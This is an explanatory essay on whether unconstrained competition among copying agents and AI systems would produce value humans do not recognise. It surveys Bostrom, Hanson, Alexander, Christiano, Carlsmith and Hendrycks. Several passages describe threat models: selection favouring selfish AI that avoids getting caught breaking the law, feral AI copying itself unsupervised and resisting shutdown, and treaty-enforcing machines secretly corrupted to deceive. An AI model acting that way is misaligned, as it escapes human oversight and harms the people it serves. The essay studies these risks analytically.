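# Whether unconstrained competition between agents would produce value that humans do not recognise

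## The question and the terms it needs

In writing about the long-term future, *unconstrained competition* means competition that no government, agreement or dominant agent limits for the sake of a good outcome. Writers usually imagine software agents that can copy themselves in minutes, alter the copies, and set them to work on other asteroids or around other stars. Energy and matter are finite, so before long every new copy uses resources that another agent also wanted. Agents that gather resources faster, waste less or fight better leave more copies. After a few million years, the agents bear little resemblance to the original ones, and nobody chose the changes because they were good.

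Most people who write about a world of unconstrained competition worry about what it would lack. In his talk "Can goodness compete?", given in San Francisco in July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith said that intense competition might erode consciousness, pleasure, beauty, leisure and concern for the weak, among other things. An audience member later suggested that the winners might lack love and beauty as humans know them but have other things that are valuable from an impartial point of view, and that humans would not list among what makes life valuable. Carlsmith answered "maybe", and added that it is hard to think about values one has not yet discovered, let alone judge whether they would arise by accident.

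Earlier in the talk, Carlsmith assumed that a good future requires agents who care about good things to have some power, though he admitted that this is not obvious. *Accidental value* is value that arises without any agent pursuing it for its goodness. If competition produced a great deal of accidental value, Carlsmith's assumption would be wrong.

Robin Hanson contributed to this debate in 1998 and 2016, Nick Bostrom in 2004 and 2014, Scott Alexander in his 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch", and Paul Christiano in 2018. The latest contributions include Carlsmith's talk and one that the AI researcher Beren Millidge gave in San Diego in December 2025 and posted in January 2026.

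### Survival, labour and obedience

Whether humans survive is a separate question from how much value the future holds. People could die out and leave a universe full of good things, or live on comfortably in one corner of a universe that has hardly any. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi observes that many writers contrast a future that humanity chooses with extinction or an AI takeover, and overlook the possibility that humanity avoids extinction but competition still determines what happens. He calls this an *evolutionary future*, one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Such a future might still be worth choosing, and Assadi leaves open how good or bad it would be.

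The answer also does not depend on whether human work stays useful. Carlsmith thinks almost no human work will stay useful in the long run, but he separates labour from the values that direct it and from the things those values are about. When parents hire a guard to watch over their sleeping children, the guard supplies the labour, the parents supply the care, and the children are what the parents value. In principle, AI systems could do all the labour in the world while human values, or simply good ones, still directed it.

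Even if engineers could get AI systems to do exactly what their makers want, the owners of those systems would still compete with one another. An owner who refuses to lie or cause suffering may lose ground to one who is willing to, and both may lose to a rival with what Carlsmith calls *locust-like values*, whose only final aims are to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A *final aim* is something an agent wants for its own sake rather than as a means to something else.

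Millidge asks the closer question of whether a world of many competing AI systems would arrive at values that humans would recognise. He thinks it might, because cooperation is a strong way to compete. If he is right, competition produces some goods that humans already have names for, but that leaves open whether there are goods without names and whether competition tends to produce them.

### Competition and selection

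Carlsmith lists features of competition without defining it. The rivals differ, either because they invent new strategies on purpose or because variation arises by itself. They need something scarce, some rivals or strategies prosper at the expense of others, and winning now makes it easier to win later. The outcome also has to depend on what the rivals are like. People wouldn't call it competition when two rocks collide and the bigger one survives, because neither rock is anything like an agent. Carlsmith also excludes the card game War, because the shuffle decides the outcome and no player is better than any other.

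In this report, *competition* is a process in which differing agents or strategies contend for something scarce and the winners gain influence over what happens next. *Selection* is the change in a population that occurs when some heritable or copied traits spread faster than others.

Selection can occur without scarcity. If two lineages start at equal size and one grows by one per cent more than the other in each round of copying, the faster lineage outnumbers the slower by about 21,000 to one after a thousand rounds (1.01 multiplied by itself a thousand times). This happens even if there is always room for both. If scarcity fixes the total, the slower lineage also shrinks in absolute numbers and eventually disappears. Whatever made it slower disappears too, whether that was a clumsy design or a habit of spending energy on music.

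Assadi's historical case, the spread of farming, has all the parts. Farmers and foragers got their food in different ways, and land was limited. Farming produced more food from the same land, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win fights over territory, which then fed still more farmers. Foragers moved away, died, or took up farming. Those who took up farming show that selection can work on practices that people copy as well as on bloodlines. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the foragers they displaced. Jared Diamond called the change the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi objects that it was not really a mistake, because nobody chose it.

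Much competition falls outside the question because it is part of a chosen arrangement. For example, firms compete for customers under laws that someone wrote for a purpose. Assadi also counts as a chosen arrangement a compromise between powerful parties that leaves all of them a little dissatisfied.

### Good for someone, and simply good

*Impartial value* is how good an outcome is from no one's particular standpoint, whoever or whatever enjoys it. It concerns what is good as an end. Money is good as a means, while wellbeing, in Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025), is what ultimately makes a life go well. The distinction matters especially under competition, since a hard-pressed agent keeps most of what it has because it is useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) draws the same distinction by tracing why it is good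 to help people in need. Helping them is good because it meets their needs, and meeting their needs is good perhaps because it pleases them. These explanations have to end at something that is good in itself, which philosophers call intrinsically good. In 1903, G. E. Moore proposed testing whether a thing is intrinsically good by imagining it existing entirely alone and judging whether its existence would be good.

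What is good *for* someone is a narrower idea than what is good. A villain's good health is good for the villain, but one may still think it makes the world worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the serenity of a Vermeer painting as an example of goodness that is not good for the painting. Welfarists hold that wellbeing is the only value. On their view, a galaxy of intricate machinery, however beautiful, is worth nothing if it contains no one whose life could go well or badly. Someone who thinks that beauty counts even when unseen could disagree.

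Philosophers disagree about what wellbeing consists of. Derek Parfit sorted the theories into three families in 1984, and *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being*, which argues against his scheme, still calls it the standard one. According to hedonistic theories, the best life for someone is the happiest, usually understood as the one with the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. According to desire-fulfilment theories, it is the life that best fulfils the person's desires. According to objective list theories, certain things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

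The choice between families of welfare theory can reverse the verdict on a competitive world. Carlsmith imagines a market of unconscious agents, one of which maximises staples and another paper clips. They make excellent trades and build new factories. A hedonist will find nothing good for anyone in this. A desire theorist who accepts that unconscious agents can have the relevant kind of desires has to say that things are going rather well. Hedonists also differ among themselves. Jeremy Bentham measured a pleasure by its intensity and duration, so on his view a barely sentient oyster that lives long enough has a better life than a fulfilled human who dies at eighty. John Stuart Mill added the quality of the pleasure, partly to avoid that sort of result. A universe crowded with faint, low-quality pleasures could rate very highly on Bentham's measure and poorly on Mill's.

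According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most common view is that one account of wellbeing holds for every individual whose life can go well or badly, including animals and perhaps AI systems. But some philosophers think that humans and non-humans need different accounts. If they are right, a list of what is good for humans could be complete and still omit things that are good for other kinds of agents.

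### On the list and off it

A *listed good* is one that human theories of the good already include. The psychologist Martin Seligman's list has five entries: positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. William Frankena's 1973 list is among the longest proposed, and runs from life, consciousness and health through truth, beauty, friendship and justice to freedom, adventure and a good reputation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that nearly every philosopher who has asked what is good will find their answer somewhere on Frankena's list.

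An *unlisted good* is something impartially good that no human theory of the good names. Frankena's list shows how hard it can be to decide which goods are unlisted. It has no entry for wild nature, which a growing number of people think valuable in itself, and the encyclopedia calls this a conspicuous omission. But Frankena could reply that a broader heading already covers wild nature, just as he put communion with God under "knowledge" and "love". If the headings are broad enough, no good is unlisted. His list also includes power, so anyone who takes that entry at face value can credit a ruthless competitor with an intrinsic good, a shortcut that Carlsmith considers and sets aside.

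The phrase "goods that humans do not recognise" can mean several things, some of which require an argument to prove more than others. The mildest reading is a listed good in an unfamiliar form. For example, two agents might share their memories directly and go to great trouble to protect each other. A human observer might see only data traffic, but this could well be friendship, which is on everybody's list of goods. Establishing such a case requires facts about the agents but no new theory of value.

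A more ambitious claim is that present lists leave out goods that humans would accept after enough reflection. The change of mind about wild nature, if it was one, suggests how this could happen. According to an essay from Forethought, a research organisation, many philosophical views hold that what is objectively valuable just is what people would want if they were ideally reflective. On those views, a good can look alien today and still be one that humans are committed to. The danger is that people could use "after reflection" to justify approving of anything. Carlsmith considers whether refining one's concepts might bring them closer to whatever evolution rewards, so that goodness and power converge. He calls this a very particular way of making one's values precise, and that seems right, because redefining the good as whatever wins does not show that the winners are good.

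Value that humans do not recognise could also mean goods that humans could never grasp, however long they thought, though it is unclear whether such goods can exist. If value depends on what humans would want under ideal reflection, they cannot, because humans would not come to want them even then. The idea is more plausible on an analysis that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Franz Brentano and others, on which a thing is intrinsically good when it is fitting to value it for its own sake. That analysis does not require that humans be able to value it. Even so, Moore's test does not help, because nobody can imagine such a good in isolation and judge it. The possibility of such goods is also not in itself a reason to expect competition to produce them.

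### Any value, net value, and a share of what was possible

"Would the result be good?" is also ambiguous. It may be about whether the result contains anything of value, whether the good in it outweighs the bad, or what fraction of the achievable value it holds.

An invented example shows how far these can diverge. A star supports a thousand colonies, and the best possible use of each is worth one unit of value, so 1,000 units are achievable. Competition fills 960 of the colonies with machinery that grows and feels nothing, which is worth zero. In another 30, agents design new equipment. Good designers have to explore, so these agents are absorbed in their work, and this is as valuable as anything could be, giving 30 units. The last ten colonies hold frontier guards kept alert by pain, and each of these colonies counts as minus one unit. The total is 30 minus 10, or 20. The star's colonies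 contain some value and are good on balance, but they hold two per cent of the value that was possible.

If the guards' pain were four times as bad, competition would still have produced something valuable, because the designers would be as absorbed as before. It would also have produced an unlisted good if their absorption is of a kind that no human has a word for. But the total would be 30 minus 40, so an empty star would have been better.

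The arithmetic assumes that goods and evils can be added up on one scale. Many philosophers doubt this, but the three answers can differ even without that assumption. Which answer matters depends on the alternative to competition. If the alternative is a lifeless universe, the relevant question is whether the total is above zero. But 20 units may be a poor result if it is possible to limit the competition instead, with some prospect of steering towards a better use of the thousand colonies.

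## How selection removes goods that cost more than they return

A lineage that spends energy on music shrinks relative to one that does not, even if nobody attacks the musicians or disapproves of them. The same happens to agents that pursue any other good that uses resources without helping them compete.

### The arithmetic

If agents that have the good (its bearers) grow one per cent less per round than agents without it, the ratio of bearers to non-bearers is multiplied by 0.99 each round. If bearers start as 99 per cent of the population, the ratio after *n* rounds is 99 × 0.99ⁿ. After 100 rounds bearers still make up 97 per cent of the population, and an observer might well conclude that the good is safe. They fall to half the population at about round 457 and to about 0.4 per cent after 1,000 rounds.

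A smaller cost only delays this. At a tenth of one per cent, the same decline takes about 10,000 rounds, which agents that copy themselves every ten minutes complete in ten weeks. Starting with nearly all agents as bearers also helps little. At a cost of one per cent, even if only one agent in a million lacks the good at first, bearers fall to half the population by about round 1,375.

The model leaves out several things that could save the good. It fixes the cost at one per cent for ever. If better technology halved the cost every 100 rounds, the total loss would be finite, and bearers would never fall below about 93 per cent of the population. The model also assumes faithful copying. If one in every thousand copies of non-bearers regained the good by accident, and bearers' copies never lost it, bearers would settle at a tenth of the population.

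A return on the good would change the result more than either of these. If music reduced its bearers' growth by one per cent but also added one and a half per cent, they would grow faster than their rivals and could go from one per cent of the population to half in about 920 rounds. The model also includes no protected refuge. Bearers who hold a star that no rival can take would keep it, however fast everyone else multiplies.

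### Minds in pieces, and minds that only work

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes two ways an advanced population might lose what makes it worthwhile. Bostrom thinks there is no strong reason for or against expecting competition to have this effect, and he aims to weaken confidence that evolution leads somewhere good.

In Bostrom's Mindless Outsourcers scenario, some people have become *uploads*: a scanner has recorded the structure of their brains, and a computer runs the result as a working mind that can copy itself. Engineers then learn to separate minds into modules and connect modules from different minds. An upload that needs its accounts done can rent an arithmetic module instead of keeping its own ability to count, and it can do the same for language and eventually for decisions about its own life. Modules that follow a common standard work together more easily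 and earn more, so the market favours them. Bostrom compares uploads that keep all their own abilities to hobbyists who knit their own cardigans. These uploads are less efficient than those that buy in their abilities, and over time they lose the competition.

Bostrom grants that minds may not divide so easily into separate modules. If a mathematics module works only with the language module it was fitted to, the most efficient combination of modules might have about as wide a range of abilities as a human mind. But he sees no good reason to assume this, since the human design may be best only for minds made of neurons.

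What is left after the outsourcing could be extremely complex, but Bostrom says whether it would be worth having may depend on what the new complexes are like. People usually value corporations and states only for what they do for humans, because these bodies have no consciousness beyond that of their members. He thinks most people would value an alien complex only if it could have conscious experience. A society without conscious beings would in a sense be uninhabited, however rich it was. This part of his verdict rests on a view of value close to welfarism, not on evolutionary reasoning.

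In the other scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, the agents may well stay conscious, but they lose humour, games, love, art, conversation and the other activities that people enjoy for their own sake. A taste for these things helped human ancestors survive, but it may not help later agents. The fittest way of life might be constant drudgery to make tiny improvements in some measure of economic output.

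Pleasures that use more resources than they return are still common, even if competition tends to remove them. Bostrom attributes this partly to human inclinations that do not fit present conditions. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as he could, but hardly any men do. Couples in rich countries have fewer children than they could support. Human reproduction is also slow, so the world economy has long grown faster than the population, which leaves people with resources to spare.

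Uploads would not be slowed in this way, since a population of them could double in days. Settling space would not restore the surplus either, because even an expansion at the speed of light brings in new resources at a rate that grows only with the square of time, while unchecked copying grows exponentially. Unless society limits copying, average income falls until agents can no longer afford to copy themselves often. An agent with that little income would badly need the one per cent it spends on dancing.

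### Displays that work because they are expensive

Slack cannot fully explain why people do "useless" things, as Bostrom admits, because they already did them in the Pleistocene. One evolutionary explanation is that some waste is useful as a signal. Only a fit peacock can grow and carry an extravagant tail, so the tail is evidence of fitness that a weak bird cannot fake. A poem or a party might work in the same way. If so, competition could preserve play or even conscious minds as signals of fitness, because the resources they use up make them hard to fake.

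Bostrom cannot rule out that displays would survive, but he doubts it. Much of the display in nature has to do with choosing mates, and advanced agents may reproduce by copying. They may also have easier ways to prove what they are. Lenders already look at bank statements rather than designer suits, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would make most showing off unnecessary. Even if displays survive, they need not be good ones, and Bostrom leaves open whether they would be more like a nightingale's song or a toad's croak. Rival Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest publicly destroyed great amounts of wealth at ceremonies, and gang violence can be a display too.

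This is a substantial concession to anyone who hopes competition will produce value by accident, but it gives no reason to expect much of it. A signal has to be hard to fake and easy for the right audience to read. Both a symphony and a bonfire of blankets can meet these conditions, so a signal can work without producing anything of value.

### Losing share and dying out

Bostrom calls agents that keep consciousness and an interest in worthwhile activities *eudaemonic agents*. They can lose to their rivals by running out of resources and going extinct, as happens to most species that meet a more efficient competitor. They can also lose while surviving indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, if they control an ever smaller share of the world's wealth.

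He also calls the second outcome a disaster, because the rivals would use up space, sunlight and matter that eudaemonic agents could have used better. He is comparing the future with what was achievable, and a small, secure population of flourishing agents might still make it good on balance. The bearers' share of the population also doesn't show which outcome has occurred, because if they fall from nearly all of the population to 0.4 per cent while it grows a thousandfold, their number still rises about fourfold.

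### Changing what it takes to win

If competition leads to one of these outcomes, Bostrom thinks the only remedies are to prevent non-eudaemonic agents from arising or to change the *fitness function*, meaning the conditions that determine which kinds of agent multiply.

To prevent new variants, advanced agents could check every copy against the original and reduce copying errors to almost nothing. But variants also arise when agents learn, enhance themselves or combine modules in untried ways. Stopping all of this would freeze society, which Bostrom thinks undesirable in itself. Perfect copying also wouldn't help if the first generation already included a few people who would happily give up leisure to make more copies of themselves, as some surely would. The one-in-a-million calculation shows that very few such people would be enough.

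The remaining option is to change the fitness function, which Bostrom prefers to do with taxes rather than bans. A tax on outsourcing and a subsidy for eudaemonic minds would limit outsourcing to the tasks where it is most useful. In the model above, a subsidy that made up the missing one per cent of growth would stop the bearers' decline. Bostrom argues that we can't rely on people who value eudaemonic agents to pay for them without a subsidy, because more productive rivals may rob these people, their values may change over long periods, and the continued existence of such agents is a public good. A million people may all want a public good and still not pay for it, because each knows that one contribution makes almost no difference.

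No single country could carry out this policy for long. A country that taxes its most efficient agents grows more slowly than a neighbour that does not, so it loses out to that neighbour just as less efficient individuals lose out to more efficient ones. Governments that foresee this may abandon the subsidy before they have lost anything. Bostrom concludes that only a *singleton*, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could carry out the policy. It might be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance, a very powerful machine, or even a moral code that everyone enforces. He also warns that creating one could make an oppressive regime global and permanent.

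Bostrom allows that eudaemonic agents might survive without any such plan. Unlike plants, intelligent agents can make treaties, and advanced ones might be able to prove that they have permanently committed themselves to an alliance. In a general war, rival coalitions would bargain for the support of agents that had not yet taken sides. Some eudaemonic agents might join the coalition that eventually won, on terms that protected them forever. Bostrom thinks this is a wasteful and dangerous way to reach a singleton, and it works only if nobody uses a weapon that kills everyone. Still, it means that less efficient agents would not necessarily go extinct. Competition itself could produce the refuge that the simple model leaves out, though its size would depend on how much the winners needed the eudaemonic agents' help.

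### Moloch

*Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) applies the same reasoning to much more than copied minds. In an Allen Ginsberg poem, Moloch, a god of child sacrifice, stands for the forces that ruin modern life. Alexander uses the name for systems that nobody can leave, even if everyone in them hates them. In one of his examples, rats reach an island full of food and spend their time making art. Their numbers grow until food runs short. One sect gives up art to look for food and loses fewer members than the artists in each generation, until no artists are left. Any rats who try to revive art also die out.

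The rats add nothing to Bostrom's argument, but many of the other cases involve no breeding. A factory owner may want to pay his workers more but be unable to, because cheaper competitors would ruin him. Countries buy weapons because their neighbours do, and all of them end up poorer and about as secure as before. In these cases agents give up the good themselves when they see a rival gain by dropping it. The loss can therefore happen within a single generation, much faster than in a model where agents that keep the good leave fewer copies of themselves.

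Alexander also asks why things are not already far worse, and finds four restraints. The first is occasional surplus, as when a whale carcass sinks to the sea floor and the first animals to find it can eat all they want. The second is physical limits, since even the cruellest slave owner has to let his slaves eat and sleep. Third, some competitions reward serving people. A coffee plantation will lose customers if its coffee gets too bad, and workers if it treats them too badly. Fourth, people coordinate through governments, guilds, religions and social disapproval.

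He expects technology to weaken the first three. Agents that copy themselves use up any surplus, and machines do not need sleep. A plantation no longer depends on its workers' goodwill once robots pick the beans, and if its pesticide sickens customers without their knowledge, it can keep selling to them while harming them. He thinks coordination might improve, but doubts it will improve enough. His solution, which resembles Bostrom's, is a "Gardener" with power over everything, probably a superintelligent machine that shares human values.

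Alexander's examples do not fully support his conclusion. He writes that the process continues until agents have traded away every value they can, but in most of his cases competition has left much of what agents value intact. By his own figures, large countries spend between 5 and 30 per cent of their budgets on defence, which leaves at least 70 per cent for other things. His forecast that the rest will also go concerns a world without the restraints, and it needs separate support.

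One reply, *Moloch*, uses elections as an example. If the best-looking candidate wins whatever the policies, competition will eliminate substance. But if a candidate needs some substance and some appearance to satisfy different groups of voters, competition preserves a minimum of both. How many goods survive depends on how many separate things a winner must be at least passably good at.

Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that the pessimism comes from seeming to assume that everyone is completely selfish, and suggests that 95 per cent selfishness might be enough for niceness to win. But an agent that gives away five per cent of its growth and gets nothing back falls behind five times as fast as the musicians did. A little unselfishness can help niceness win only if it brings something in return, for example because people will take some trouble to punish cheats.

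### Selection among AI systems

In 2023 the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks applied evolutionary reasoning to AI systems that companies and armies develop in competition with one another. He used the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks argued that AI systems will meet all three, because there will be many of them with different designs, developers will build new ones out of old ones, and users will adopt some more widely than others.

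Hendrycks then argues that selection will favour selfish systems, meaning those that spread their own kind at the expense of others, intentionally or not. In his argument, scruples are a disadvantage because they remove options. An AI system with the rule "never break the law" has fewer ways to succeed than one with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law". The second system does better when breaking the law would help it succeed, so a company that insists on the first may fall behind. Evolution has produced altruism towards relatives and towards partners who can return a favour, but Hendrycks expects neither kind to protect humans, because AI systems will not be related to people and will eventually need nothing from them.

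This is mainly an argument that humans will fare badly. Hendrycks accepts that the same mechanisms could lead AI systems to treat each other well. Such a world might contain a good deal of value with no humans in it.

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich object that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. The first is minimal and requires only Lewontin's three conditions, which hold even when a breeder decides who reproduces. The second is blind selection, where nobody decides, and it produces the ruthless creatures that worry Hendrycks. Dogs satisfy all three conditions, yet breeders have made many of them meek and obedient, largely by killing the aggressive ones or not letting them breed.

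On this view, humans have so far domesticated AI systems too, by deciding which ones to develop, copy and release. Domesticated systems can still be dangerous, since a military could breed AI systems for lethality, just as some breeders have bred dogs for fighting. But Boudry and Friederich see no reason to expect AI systems to be selfish by default. They add that evolution comes in degrees, and that AI development is far from the standard biological case because developers borrow ideas from one another and redesign whole systems in a single step.

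Boudry and Friederich argue that market competition need not stop developers from choosing which traits AI systems have, as breeders do with animals. They point to aviation, which became much safer while airlines competed for passengers. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed Pan Am's poor security, the legal settlements contributed to the company's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich make a similar case for nuclear power. They concede that AI has more uses than a reactor and that its makers understand it less well, but breeders shaped animals for thousands of years without understanding heredity.

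The airline example is weaker evidence about unconstrained competition. Airlines became safer because passengers could judge them, courts could fine them and regulators could ground them. Regulators and liability laws are limits that people chose for the sake of a good outcome. Like Hendrycks, Boudry and Friederich expect that if AI systems "go feral" without such limits, copying themselves unsupervised and fighting over computing power and money, selection will produce agents that seek dominance and resist being switched off.

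Even then, they suggest, very intelligent systems might take charge of their own evolution rather than submit to a blind and clumsy process. Bostrom's point about countries suggests that a single such mind would not have to submit, but several rivals might, because each could plan its successors with great care and still lose to another whose successors carried fewer costly goods. Selection can remove a good from planned designs as well as from random ones, as long as the good has a cost and the designs get copied. A foresighted designer may even drop a costly good sooner than a random mutation would.

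### Two premises

If a good helps agents compete more than it hinders them, for example because agents who care about each other work together better, the factor in the arithmetic rises above one and competition spreads the good. The pessimistic argument leaves out this case because it includes only the hindrance. Predicting which goods would disappear requires knowing both effects for each good, and neither Bostrom nor Alexander tries to measure either one.

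An agent can protect a final aim from selection by postponing it, but the argument also assumes that agents who want good things behave differently from their rivals and lose ground as a result. For example, an agent that loves music can put off playing any until its rivals are no longer a threat. Until then, it puts no resources into music and grows as fast as an agent with no interest in it, so selection has no difference in behaviour to act on. Bostrom mentions this possibility in passing when he says that some eudaemonic agents might survive by keeping their inclinations permanently suppressed. If the rivalry never ends, though, the agent keeps its love of music but never plays any.

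## When competition changes what agents ultimately want

If capable agents generally postpone what they love until the competition is over, as the music lover could, competition will change how they work without changing what they ultimately want. The long-run future will then depend on which aims had the most resources behind them at the start, and most of the good in it will exist because someone wanted it. Accidental value matters far more if competition also selects among final aims, because there may be nobody left who wants to use the resources they have won for anything good.

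### Winning first and spending later

Carlsmith imagines a utilitarian, who wants as much wellbeing as possible, competing with a paperclip maximiser, an AI system whose only final aim is to make paperclips. Both need energy, factories and protection from attack, so they do the same things until the competition ends, when the utilitarian makes happy minds and the maximiser makes paperclips.

Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, applies this idea to humans competing with an unaligned AI system, one whose aims conflict with theirs. The assumption is that for any strategy the AI could use to influence the long-run future, a human group of similar size has an analogous strategy that gains it about as much "flexible" influence. Influence is flexible if its holders can decide later how to use it, which matters because humans do not yet know what they want in the long run.

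Suppose unaligned AI controls one per cent of the world's resources, and humans control the rest in 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI system and able to copy whatever it does. By symmetry, each group should expect to end up with as much influence as the AI system, so humans together should get 99 per cent of the universe. Christiano credits this argument to Jessica Taylor.

Copying is easiest when the strategy is to gather resources. An AI system that works for humans can make the same investments as an unaligned one and give the profits to humans. It is harder to copy an agent that succeeds by favouring partners who share its values, since this works only for agents with plenty of such partners. Christiano says a majority can steal this kind of strategy from a minority, but not the reverse. The argument is therefore less reassuring for a few good agents in a world of indifferent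 ones than for the 99 groups.

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail and concludes that it "isn't really true", though close enough to the truth to work with. One is that people also want things now. If humans hold 99 per cent of resources but invest only a tenth of them in the long-run future, an AI system that invests all of its one per cent may end up with about nine per cent of the influence. Christiano treats this as a one-time loss, which a majority might recover by taxing savers. In the comments on the essay, Wei Dai replied that even a one-time loss could mean losing much of the universe's potential value. He also doubted that humans would always understand a rival's subtler strategies well enough to copy them.

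### Races that nobody wants to run

Carlsmith thinks that people often confuse two problems and that Alexander's essay on Moloch does not separate them well enough. The first is *negative-sum dynamics*, in which competition leaves every party worse off than some available alternative would. The second is the failure of *strategy-stealing*, in which having good aims is itself a handicap, even if nobody wastes anything.

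His main example of negative-sum dynamics is a race to settle space, which Hanson (1998) modelled mathematically in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*. Colonists land at an "oasis", such as a star, build up resources there, and launch "seeds" towards other oases. Whoever arrives first keeps the oasis, because it is hard to enforce a claim against seeds that travel at a large fraction of the speed of light. Each colony can launch *N* seeds, where *N* is the resources it has left after building a launching facility, divided by the resources each seed requires. If one in every *A* seeds survives the journey, each frontier colony has *N*/*A* successful offspring.

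Hanson shows that at the leading edge this ratio falls to one. If frontier colonies had two successful offspring each, some could launch earlier or aim further, accept more losses, and pull ahead without dying out. Others could then do the same, until no growth was left to trade for speed. So colonies grow enormously at each star and lose almost all of that growth on the way to the next. These losses make tough seeds so valuable that a million seeds that penetrate twice as far, or a thousand that penetrate four times as far, are worth as much as a trillion ordinary ones.

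Hanson's model predicts large regions of unused resources behind the frontier, although the paper's title suggests that the colonists burn everything. Colonists who fall behind hurry to catch up instead of staying for slow projects. The waste therefore includes unused stars as well as stars used for fuel.

An invented example shows why the racers might want a treaty. Two equally strong civilisations sit at opposite ends of a row of 100 galaxies. Either can travel faster by burning 40 per cent of each galaxy it reaches. If neither does, each gets 50 intact galaxies. If only one does, it reaches 90 galaxies and keeps the equivalent of 54, while the other gets 10. Each is therefore tempted to burn, but if both do, each reaches 50 and keeps the equivalent of only 30. Both would sign a treaty that guaranteed them 50 intact galaxies each, provided they could trust each other to keep it.

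Agreements like this do not always need a government. Assadi describes fishers in Alanya, Turkey, who in the 1970s limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered spots. They drew lots for the spots and moved to the next one each day, so everyone had a turn at the good ones. They policed the system themselves.

Civilisations light-years apart would find it harder to check on each other. Assadi discusses "treaty bots", machines that rivals would build together to enforce an agreement, but warns that one side might secretly corrupt them. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants wrote software that looked legitimate but gave false results in a fictional nuclear disarmament inspection. The winning program could identify an object with very little fissile material as a real warhead. Assadi thinks it is too early to be confident that future technology will favour transparency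 over deception.

Hanson's model also assumes that colonists' values vary or change enough for selection to act on them, so not everyone need regret the race. After many generations, the frontier may belong to colonists who no longer mind the waste and would not sign a treaty, so any agreement would have to come before then. Hanson (2008) similarly argued that the "personalities" of our descendants in space depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

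However, selection may not have enough time to change what agents ultimately want. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that colonists in Hanson's model make short hops, so they go through many generations. The paper's own model of long-range settlement has only a few generations, and competition within the expanding civilisation might lead to different strategies.

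### A rival who wants the race itself

In Carlsmith's example, an agent with locust-like values reaches a galaxy and burns it to reach the next one perhaps one per cent faster. A paperclip maximiser would hate to do this as much as a utilitarian would, because it wants the galaxy for paper clips. The maximiser and the utilitarian would race only reluctantly and could agree to stop, but the locust would refuse because it wants to burn galaxies quickly.

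In the row of 100 galaxies, the locust has no reason to sign a treaty, because it would get the same 50 galaxies it could reach by racing an equal rival and would have to leave them intact. Copying the locust may not help the rival either. If both burn 95 per cent of every galaxy, the rival keeps 50 galaxies but has only the equivalent of two and a half left to use.

Any advantage the locust has comes from its willingness to destroy things that others want to keep. Having good aims would barely slow a probe. An interstellar probe needs a great deal of stored information to navigate and build factories, and an instruction to create good lives once the race is over would add almost nothing. If the instruction slowed the probe by one part in a trillion, the probe would fall a hundredth of a light-year behind over ten billion light-years. A rival that was one per cent faster would be 100 million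 light-years ahead by then.

Nobody knows whether burning a galaxy would make a probe much faster. A probe already travelling at 99.5 per cent of the speed of light cannot go one per cent faster, however much it burns. Because the universe is expanding, probes can also reach only the nearest few billion light-years, which limits the lead that a small difference in speed can produce. Locusts might still win, but these facts make it less certain that the most wasteful strategy is also the most competitive.

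Carlsmith admits that he is cheating a little, since he can search all possible values for the set that competes best against good values, and real competition may never find it. But he also sees a gradual pressure towards locust-like values. Agents need power and growth to achieve almost anything. Those who come to want them for their own sake may gain a small advantage, and so may descendants who want them a little more. A population could therefore become more locust-like without anyone designing it to.

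### Scruples, threats and persuasion

More ordinary rivals can have advantages too. As Hendrycks argued, scruples remove options, and an agent can't copy a ruthless rival's extra strategies without giving up its scruples. Christiano thinks strong scruples about how to gain resources probably violate the assumption, unless the majority can agree to crush anyone unscrupulous.

Sometimes the winning method itself causes the harm that a good agent wants to prevent. If the most productive economy runs on suffering or tyranny, a paperclip maximiser can adopt it without regret, but a utilitarian has to count the suffering as a loss. If the competition lasts for a billion years, the good the utilitarian does afterwards may never make up for that loss. Carlsmith argues that the success of liberal societies, which people often cite as evidence that decent arrangements win, covers about a hundred years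 and a small part of the range of possible political systems.

A minority can also exploit the fact that others have more to lose. Christiano gives an example in which 99 per cent of agents hold one set of values and one per cent hold another. The minority threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half, and the majority has no equivalent threat. Agents who want to protect living humans have a further weakness, because an enemy that cares only about paper clips could threaten to release a plague. But Christiano allows that either side could be the more vulnerable one, because machines rely on complicated infrastructure.

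Competition can also act directly on what agents want. It may be easier to convert people to a simple ideology, such as "maximise the complexity of the universe", than to subtle values that take a lifetime to understand. The simple values can then spread even if the agents who hold them are no better at gathering resources. Agents may also gain an advantage by not reflecting. An agent might be horrified to learn that its strategy causes suffering, but if it never asks, it can act while a more careful rival is still thinking.

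A questioner at Carlsmith's talk objected that many of these asymmetries could favour either side, since a bad agent can also have scruples or things it refuses to destroy. Carlsmith accepted that this depends on the rival, but he still thought the need for ruthlessness was a reason to worry about good agents in general. The list shows many ways strategy-stealing can fail, but not how often the failures would favour worse values.

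### If space favours the defender

A commenter on the published talk thought Carlsmith was too worried about locusts, because conflict in space probably favours defenders. The commenter put the chance that it does at perhaps 80 per cent, and concluded that doing nothing about locusts would lose about 20 per cent of the future's expected value.

Here "favours defenders" means that whoever reaches resources first can protect them with little effort. Targets in space are so far away that reaching them soon enough takes a lot of resources, so a small part of what a star provides might be enough to hold it against anyone who did not send far more. The commenter gave little further support for the 80 per cent. Carlsmith says he keeps meeting people who are confident that space warfare favours defence, and he finds their confidence surprising.

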